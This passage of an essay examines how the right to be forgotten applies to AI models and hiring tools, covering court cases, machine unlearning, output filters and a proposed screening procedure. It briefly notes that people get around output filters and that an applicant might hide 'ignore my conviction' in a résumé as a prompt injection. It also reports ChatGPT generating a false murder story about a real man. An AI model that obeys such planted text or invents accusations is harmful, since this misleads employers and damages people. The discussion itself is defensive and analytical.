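| Change since | Matter settled | No remorse | Guilty plea and remorse | Legally rehabilitated |
| Result | Delisting | Refused | Delisting | Name removed from online article |

The passage of time does not always entitle an offender to be forgotten. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Germany's refusal to remove from press archives the names of two people convicted of murdering a well-known actor. The case was still of public interest, and the two had themselves approached the media to try to get it reopened. In *Hurbain* the court noted that some offences are so serious that their significance does not fade; in the terms used earlier, these offences have a high floor.

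None of these judgments sets a fixed rate at which the case for keeping a report available weakens over time. Germany's constitutional court has warned against borrowing fixed deadlines from other areas of law to decide when a news report should stop being available. Italy's highest civil court comes closer to setting a rate, because it tends to give privacy more priority in direct proportion to the time since publication, but it generally prefers updating an old article to deleting it.

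If Dana lived in Europe and a newspaper had named her in 2015, she could point out that she is not a public figure, she repaid the money, and a court sealed the conviction. The search engine's operator could reply that she stole from an employer and is again applying to handle an employer's money. That makes her theft more relevant to an employer than the doctor's accident was to his patients. Her apology and repayment distinguish her from NT1, and I expect they would matter, but none of the cases settles hers.

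### Correcting a falsehood and forgetting a fact

The High Court noted that the phrase "right to be forgotten" can mislead because it covers two complaints. A person may object that information is false, or that it is true but should no longer appear under their name. NT2 raised both complaints in objecting to eleven links, and the judge found that one of the articles falsely suggested he had profited from his crime.

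When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The story included some true details, such as his home town. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf, objecting only to the false information.

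Holmen's complaint doesn't depend on how much time has passed. The story was false from the start, so he should not have to wait, show remorse or prove that he has no public role. Dana can't dispute that a court convicted her of theft in 2015, so her case depends on how long ago the theft was and what she has done since.

The two complaints also call for different technical remedies. *Models in the dark*, a survey from Karlstad University in Sweden (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), points out that models can generate information that was never in their training data. Deleting documents about Holmen might therefore remove only true facts. A model's knowledge of Dana's conviction, by contrast, could come from a real article that someone can find and delete.

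Some cases need both remedies or fall between them. If an appeal court overturns a conviction, an article that was accurate when published needs an update. If a model forgets Dana's conviction, it should leave the subject out of its answers, because a statement such as "no court has ever convicted her" would be false.

### Following one conviction through a model

Suppose a local newspaper's website still has a 2015 article about Dana's conviction. A search engine's index connects her name to the article's address. Delisting breaks that connection but leaves the article online. As the High Court explained, a delisted link can still appear in searches that don't use the person's name, such as a search for thefts in Dana's town.

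A language model has no such index entry. Its developer may have copied the article into a training dataset years ago. If the newspaper replaces Dana's name with an X today, that copy will still name her. Deleting the copy keeps it out of future training but doesn't change a model already trained on it.

The model may or may not have learned anything about Dana, because models do not memorise everything in their training data. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet. The model may therefore retain nothing usable from one local article, but it would probably retain something from coverage of a national scandal.

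An assistant can also find the article through a web search, even if the model didn't learn it in training. If a recruiter asks about Dana, the assistant may read the article and include the theft in its summary, perhaps as if it were recent. Delisting helps only if the assistant uses a search service that has removed the link, and only for searches on her name. This summary is much like the profile that worried the European Court of Justice in 2014, but it may be harder to check because the recruiter need not open the article.

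| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the name from the article | New readers and web crawlers no longer find it there | Earlier copies and trained models |
| Delisting | One search engine stops showing the link for her name | The article, other searches and trained models |
| Deleting the training copy | Future models don't learn from that copy | Existing models and other copies |
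| Retraining without the article | A new model that never learned from it | Old versions of the model, and the live web |
| Machine unlearning | Less influence from the article, or none | Possible traces, and the live web |
| Output filtering | The product stops giving the information | The weights, and ways around the filter |

A complete remedy for Dana would need several of these at once, because retraining a model would achieve little if its search tool could still find the article.

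### How far a model can unlearn

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, from approximate ones, which only suppress the data's influence.

One approach divides the training data into separate groups, or shards. Suppose a developer trains one small model on each of twenty shards and combines the models' answers. If Dana's article is in only one shard, the developer has to retrain only one model to remove it, but if eight shards contain copies, the developer has to find and retrain eight. The developer must also choose this design before training begins.

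Another approach, gradient subtraction, adjusts the finished model by reversing the direction of training, which makes the article's words less likely. This takes much less computation than retraining, but Kolpakov warns in *The AI right to unlearn* that such methods often leave traces. They can also damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Grasshoff and colleagues cite research in which performance could fall exponentially as more data was removed, and in which the damage affected some groups of people more than others.

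There is no agreed test of whether unlearning has worked. Developers can plant invented facts, called canaries, in the training data and check whether the model outputs them. Only someone who controls the training can run this test, and it measures the model's general tendency to leak training data rather than what it retains about Dana.

Asking the model about the theft isn't a sufficient test either, because a model that can no longer describe the theft might still score her application lower if it associates her name with dishonesty. To check, a researcher could submit the same application under her name and under several invented ones. If it consistently scored lower under her name, that would suggest the model had retained something about her, though the names themselves could also affect the scores.

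Unlearning can expose the data it is meant to hide, because someone who can query a model before and after the change can look for what disappeared. Grasshoff and colleagues cite an attack by Bertran and colleagues (2024) that recovered deleted data with high confidence, although it targeted simple models rather than large language models.

An output filter avoids these problems because it leaves the weights unchanged. It checks the question or the answer and blocks certain information. It can take effect immediately, but people have found ways around such filters. A filter that blocks a name may also block answers about other people who share it. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that filters do not technically erase anything and are best suited to emergencies.

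### Whether a model contains personal data

If a model contained no personal data, there would be nothing in its weights to erase under Article 17. At the request of the Irish authority, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, addressed in December 2024 whether models contain such data. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, rather than assume that it is.

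A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model would not be anonymous if a recruiter could readily get it to reveal Dana's conviction from its weights.

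Under the opinion, employers who use another company's model that retains personal data should also make an appropriate check that the developer did not process that data unlawfully. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use.

Even when the GDPR applies, regulators and scholars disagree about what a developer must do. Grasshoff and colleagues report that Juliussen and colleagues (2023) think Article 17 can entitle a person to full retraining, because they believe no other method has a proven guarantee. France's data protection authority, CNIL, accepts in its 2026 guidance that the very high cost of retraining can, in principle, justify refusing a request.

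CNIL also thinks developers generally can't yet identify a particular person in a model, and may be able to rely on this when they refuse a request. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that reading this exception broadly would create a dangerous loophole. A user might type Dana's name and be told about her conviction, while the developer truthfully claimed it could not locate her in the weights. If the model reliably gives this answer, the developer could at least block it.

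Other companies may have their own copies of the model or versions adapted from it. Grasshoff and colleagues call the adapted versions "models in the dark", because the person concerned usually has no way of knowing about them. Under Article 19, a developer that gives a model to particular companies must tell them about a correction or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. According to CNIL, the developer would then have to send them an updated version.

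This is nearly impossible for models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama models, for example, have had over a billion downloads. Article 17 requires a developer that has made data public to take reasonable steps to inform others of an erasure request, but the GDPR has no equivalent duty for corrections. Someone in Holmen's position could therefore get less help with downstream copies if he asked only for a correction, even though the information about him was false.

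### Asking OpenAI to remove an old conviction

OpenAI accepts removal requests from people with or without a ChatGPT account. Its form covers information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, so Holmen and Dana would use the same form for different reasons.

The company says it weighs privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers the person's public role, the accuracy, age and sensitivity of the information, and its effect on the person's life and opportunities, among other factors. For convictions, it considers how much time has passed, whether the information is up to date and whether the public still has an interest in it. No single factor decides every case. The list resembles the one in *Hurbain*, and neither gives a number of years. Remorse is not on the company's list, though an applicant could describe it when explaining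 how circumstances have changed.

When someone makes this request, OpenAI asks for proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to chats in which the information appears. Dana would have to tell another company about a conviction that a court sealed, and she may never see the chats that harm her, because they take place in recruiters' accounts. If OpenAI refuses, a European applicant can complain to a data protection authority.

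A successful request stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. It doesn't remove the article from its website or from search engines, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to changing the model's weights. It also may not help with a screening tool that another company has built on an OpenAI model.

Americans have weaker legal protection. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025) note in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* that the United States has no federal right to be forgotten. A 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1008, addresses the right to have personal information deleted from AI systems that can output it. Higa and colleagues question whether such protections also cover the data used to train those systems.

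### Press freedom, history and warnings

Hurbain argued that an archive is useful only if it is complete, and that historians need minor news stories as evidence of how people lived. He also thought it outdated to rely on a paper copy when newspapers are moving online. The European Court of Human Rights replied that *Le Soir* could also keep its original digital version, and that the order changed only a name. It acknowledged that publishers might respond to such orders by omitting names from future reports or keeping articles offline. To limit this risk, it requires publishers to review old articles only when someone asks. Five judges dissented, and Tomlinson reports that the free-speech organisations Media Defence and Article 19 criticised the judgment.

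These objections are weaker when the remedy applies only to a chatbot, because the newspaper's archive remains intact. European law treats publishers and search engines differently for a similar reason. In NT1, the High Court rejected Google's attempt to rely on an exemption for journalism. However, if most people ask a chatbot instead of searching an archive, removing a name from its answers could hide the event almost as effectively as removing the article. A private company would make that decision, usually without the public hearing a court provides.

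A company can also make the mistake of refusing too many requests. Higa and colleagues worry that developers will use the exceptions for research and free expression to reject requests that deserve to succeed. A historian studying theft in the 2010s might need the article about Dana, but that research would rarely require a chatbot to mention her name to an employer unprompted.

The need to warn people about someone who is still dangerous is harder to meet with a general rule. A filter that hid every conviction older than ten years would protect Dana, but it could also protect someone like NT1, whose later conduct gave the public reason to be wary. An exception for serious offences would not solve this, because NT1's continuing dishonesty was part of what made his past relevant.

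The High Court could assess that dishonesty because both men brought their claims to trial. It found NT2 an honest and generally reliable witness, and found that NT1 had misled it. OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts and relies on the information supplied with a request. NT1 could therefore claim as much remorse as NT2 on a web form without being cross-examined.

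## Building time limits into systems that judge people

A removal request can change what a chatbot tells a recruiter, but it doesn't change an employer's screening tool. The employer controls what the tool's model reads, which instructions come with the file, how the system calculates a result and how long it keeps that result. Each of these choices could limit the weight of an old offence. None of the studies described so far compared these options on applicants with old convictions, so the evidence for them comes from related tasks.

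### Removing expired records first

A filter is a program that processes the background report before the model receives it. It needs each record's type, dates and legal status, as well as the job, the applicable law and today's date. It removes the items that the employer is not allowed to use and passes the rest to the model. Because a court sealed Dana's 2015 conviction, the filter would delete it, and the model would not have to disregard it.

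Ordinary code applies time limits well when the facts are right, as Zhyrko and colleagues' date problems showed. Most failures start in the background report. A conviction may have no date, or a sealing order may not have reached the database. If the filter lets doubtful items through, it harms people with badly kept records. If it blocks them, it hides some recent convictions. Someone outside the hiring team could settle these cases.

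A filter can also miss conclusions that other software drew from the record. Suppose a recruitment agency's tool read about Dana's theft in 2019 and stored the label "integrity risk: high". The label includes no offence or date, so it passes through the filter that deletes the conviction. The filter's own log can also reveal to a recruiter that Dana had a record, if it shows an entry such as "one item removed".

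### Stating a rule in the prompt

An employer can instead give the model the whole file with a rule such as "Give no weight to convictions more than seven years old". This takes almost no effort, and it also covers convictions mentioned in untidy material, such as a cover letter, where a filter might miss them. But the earlier evidence on ignoring information gives little assurance that the model will comply.

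The rule above is also ambiguous. Suppose an applicant stole in November 2019, a court convicted him in February 2020 and his sentence ended that August. In December 2026, more than seven years have passed since the theft, but not since the conviction or the end of the sentence. The rule should name the starting event and give today's date.

The apparent source of an instruction also matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority by default to instructions inside quoted text or a tool's output. If a background report contains the line "Sealed: do not consider", a model that follows the spec may use the line as information but need not obey it, so the employer has to put the rule in its own instructions. The same default protects the employer from an applicant who hides "ignore my conviction" in a résumé.

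### Calculating the penalty outside the model

Another option is to withhold the conviction from the model and use ordinary code to set its weight. The model scores the rest of the application, then the code calculates a penalty from the type and date of the offence and subtracts it from the score.

Suppose an applicant has an old theft conviction that no court has sealed. The employer sets the penalty for a new theft at 20 points and halves it every 2.4 years, roughly the half-life of the extra risk in the New York data. The penalty is 4.7 points after five years and 1.1 after ten. An applicant with the same dates as Dana would lose half a point. To keep such a small penalty from deciding a ranking, the employer could treat any penalty below one point as zero, which would end the penalty after about ten years and four months.

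Applicants can see this rule and challenge it. Fenwick and colleagues accept Kleinberg and colleagues' (2018) point that people can inspect an algorithm's inputs and trade-offs in ways they can't inspect a parole board's reasoning. That is true of a few lines of code, but much less so of a language model's weights.

The visible numbers may still be wrong. The half-life comes from data on young people first arrested in 1980, and the 20 points aren't based on any data. If the model also reads about the conviction, it counts against the applicant twice. Explicit dates don't guarantee good forecasts either, as the Durham police tool showed. The code also ignores evidence of reform unless the employer adds a way to count it.

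### Making old judgments expire

Fenwick and colleagues argue that conclusions drawn from a recorded event, such as a "high risk" label based on a conviction, should last only for a set period.

To reassess the agency's label for Dana, a system would need the date of the label, the reason for it and evidence of her conduct since 2019. It would then assign her a new label or none. The RAND team's reset principle supports this approach.

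Reassessment can easily become a formality. A system that processes the same file again will probably return the same label. If the prompt includes the earlier label, the new one may drift towards it, as models' scores did when their prompts included previous scores. The reassessment should use new evidence and leave out the old label. If nobody completes it by the due date, the system should remove the label.

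Copies are harder to control. Fenwick and colleagues want reassessment to cover classifications that are used to make later ones. If the agency sold its label to a landlord's screening company, deleting the original would not help Dana rent a flat. Each copy would need the same expiry date, and any later score based on the label would need to expire with it.

### Checking verdicts afterwards

An audit checks a sample of decisions or test files to see whether old offences had more effect than the employer's rule allows. It can detect a failure in any of the other measures, but only after the system has rejected people.

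Employers often make too few real decisions to show whether a system still counts convictions it is forbidden to consider. Suppose such a conviction lowers the chance of an interview from 60% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an employer would need about 1,500 applicants with such a conviction and 1,500 without. A firm that receives forty applicants a year with such a conviction would need decades. Invented applications are more practical, because an auditor can create thousands of pairs that differ only in the criminal record.

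Such a test should cover the whole system, including the filter and the prompt, as Roy and colleagues recommend for hiring tools. It should run again whenever the supplier changes the model. The test can only compare the system with a rule that someone has already chosen for how quickly an offence should lose weight.

### Four rights and what they cost

Fenwick and colleagues would turn some of these design choices into duties. They propose a "right to remain unfinished", under which no record or profile could finally settle who a person is or may become. Four narrower rights would put it into practice. They wrote about criminal justice, so applying these rights to a private employer would extend their proposal. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether the rights would work.

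| Proposed right | Technical measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weight of older records | A penalty that code reduces with time | Less accurate forecasts if the weight falls faster than the risk |
| Re-evaluation | An appeal to someone who can consider new evidence and change the result | Staff time, and disclosure by the applicant |
| Reassessment of inferences | An expiry date on every stored label or score | Repeated work, and fresh data about the person |
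| Time limits on use | A filter between the archive and the model | Any risk that remains after the limit |

The case for limiting an old record's weight is partly about who should have to justify using it. People tend to keep using information already in a file until someone objects. Fenwick and colleagues would make the institution explain why the old event is still relevant. An employer would then have to defend a number such as the 20 points above before using it, instead of waiting for Dana to complain.

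The right to re-evaluation applies even when the record is accurate and the original assessment was reasonable. A person could accept that she was a high risk in 2015 but argue, with evidence of work, education or treatment, that it is unfair to call her one now. The right guarantees a new review but not a different result, and it is more helpful to people who can document their lives.

The rights can also conflict. Asking for re-evaluation may mean telling an employer about a conviction that a time limit would have hidden. Regular reassessment requires information about someone's recent behaviour, which could be used to justify monitoring people for years after an offence. Deleting the label on a fixed date avoids this, but it treats someone who has offended again the same as someone who hasn't, unless the new offence has its own record.

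A time limit on use stops certain decisions from drawing on a record after a set period, but the record can stay in an archive for research, accountability or the victim's sake. This suits sealed and spent convictions best. For an unsealed conviction, an employer would have to choose between a fixed limit and a gradual decline in the conviction's weight, with the trade-offs described earlier. Fenwick and colleagues expect that rights based on forgiveness will be hard to establish in law because of public demand for harsh punishment.

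### When every employer uses the same model

A model can pass the consistency tests for a discount curve without judging old offences any less severely than recent ones. For example, a model might rate a theft at 8 whether it happened last week or thirty years ago, for every wording and every offender. It would pass because its ratings never rise with time and don't vary with the wording or the offender.

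The harm grows when many employers use that model. Suppose ten employers each turn away 60% of applicants with an old theft conviction. If they decide independently, someone with such a conviction who applies to all ten has a 0.6% chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, and it always gives the same person the same answer, that chance is 60%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of one firm would not reveal the difference.

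Different models can also agree with each other. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, September 2026) measured how often they reject the same job applicants. The study used ten open models from ten developers, and compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. A prompt described a vacancy and two invented applicants, and the model had to choose one to interview. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a Black or white man or woman, aged 22 to 35 or 45 to 58.

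The study used ten pairs of applicants for each of 76 occupations, with eight versions of each pair. Each model judged every version 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of 121,600 choices per model. Bone and colleagues called an applicant "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

| Result | Base models | After further training |
|---|---|---|
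| Applicants systemically excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Range across the eight groups | 2.9% to 8.3% | 12.2% to 21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by how well skills, job titles and degrees matched the vacancy | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the increase in exclusion came from models agreeing about who was better qualified. The average correlation between two models' choices, with demographic differences averaged out, rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. An employer might welcome this agreement because it suggests better selection, but it also means that the models reject the same people repeatedly.

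Age accounted for most of the differences between groups. After further training, 20.1% of the older applicants were systemically excluded, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. The training lowered older applicants' chance of selection by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with declines in eight of the ten models. For race, most of the average shift came from two models. In the Olmo family of models, the researchers traced the age bias to the stage that trains a model on example answers. That stage also brought the greatest improvement in matching qualifications to jobs, so a developer can't simply leave it out.

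The study did not include criminal records. Models might agree about an old theft because they learned from similar text, but Wu's simulated jurors show that models can disagree a good deal about wrongdoing. The 17.3% is also not an estimate of how many people would fail everywhere, because every model compared the applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, whereas Dana would face different rivals at each firm. The profiles were much shorter than real résumés, and all the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

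Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that show how closely different firms' biases match, because no single firm can see this. They also suggest that firms create their own training data instead of relying on shared public datasets. A small company that rents a model can't easily create its own data. Some random variation between employers would give Dana more chances, but whether she got a job would depend partly on luck.

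A time limit addresses the cause more directly because it removes the old theft from every decision. If a large supplier included a filter in its product by default, every customer would apply the limit without designing their own filter. But a mistake in that filter, such as counting from the wrong date, would also affect every customer.

### What developers' published rules cover

Model developers publish general rules that could affect such judgments. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says there that it will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". A verdict that kept the same people from jobs at thousands of firms might count as this. But the sentence containing the phrase is about human autonomy and civic life, and the overview it appears in does not define exclusion.

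The overview also commits the company to protecting people's privacy in their interactions with AI, but Dana may never interact with the tool that judges her. The overview gives sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of an error, which would cover an invented conviction but not her real one. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Protect people's privacy" and "Uphold fairness" among the rules in an earlier version, but neither heading specifies how long a conviction should count.

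Businesses that build on the models have wide discretion. OpenAI expects those that impose overly restrictive rules on users to lose out to competitors. This competition gives Dana little protection, because the user is the recruiter, who may be satisfied with a tool that rejects her.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has a similar gap. Under it, Claude should generally follow a business's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate purpose, and give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. "Reject anyone with a history of dishonesty" has an obvious purpose for a bookkeeping job. Some protections, including those against privacy violations and illegal discrimination, apply whatever the business says, but they protect users, and Dana is normally a third party.

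The constitution does give third parties some weight. Significant harm to them can be a reason not to follow a business's instructions, and privacy and fair treatment are among the values Claude should weigh. Anthropic also suggests treating an answer as a policy, by imagining 1,000 users who send the same message. Its example is a question about dangerous household chemicals, where the concern is what the senders might do. For screening, it would be more useful to imagine 1,000 employers sending Dana's file. She would lose one job if one employer rejected her, but the same answer to all of them could end her career as a bookkeeper.

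Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but it accepts that rules make more sense when errors do serious harm, when judgment may be unreliable, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Old convictions fit these conditions fairly well, because a wrong rejection can make someone lose a livelihood, small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, and applicants can use software to write moving apologies. These are good reasons for an employer to set the time limit itself. None of the passages above gives an age at which an offence stops counting.

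### A procedure for Dana's application

The procedure below is a proposal, and an employer could choose other numbers. It assumes that the background report wrongly includes Dana's sealed conviction and that the law forbids the employer from using that conviction. Local law may require further steps.

1. The background company sends its report to a records officer who has no part in hiring. Dana's application goes into the hiring system separately, and neither the recruiter nor the model receives the report.
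2. A program checks the legal status of each item, then compares its dates with today's date and the rules for the job. It deletes the sealed conviction, and the officer tells the company that the report should not have contained it. If the status were missing, the officer would have five working days to find out, and the application would meanwhile go ahead as if there were no record.
3. If the law allowed the employer to use the conviction, code would calculate a penalty from a published curve. Dana's penalty is zero.
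4. The program removes her name, contact details and any stored risk label from the application. If her cover letter mentions the theft, the officer asks whether she wants to take that passage out.
5. The model scores her skills and experience from 0 to 100, without access to web search. Every applicant's prompt contains today's date and the same instruction to give criminal records no weight and not to mention them. Code then subtracts any penalty. Dana scores 72.
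6. Another program checks the model's written answer for references to a conviction before the recruiter sees it. The recruiter decides whom to interview, and must read in full every application within five points of the cut-off.
7. If the recruiter rejects Dana, she receives the main reasons, the number of points she lost for a criminal record (none) and instructions for an appeal. Every rejected applicant gets the same form, so the form itself doesn't reveal who has a record.
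8. Dana has ten working days to appeal, and the employer keeps one interview place open until it has decided any appeals. The records officer searches the saved prompt for the conviction or any label based on it. If either is there, the score is void and the model scores a corrected file in a new conversation. A manager who has not seen the first score then reads the application and decides. Dana does not have to mention the theft or prove that she has changed. An applicant with a conviction that the employer may use can offer evidence of reform, and the manager can cancel the penalty. Once the appeal is over, the employer may archive the score if the law requires it, but may not use it to judge her next application.
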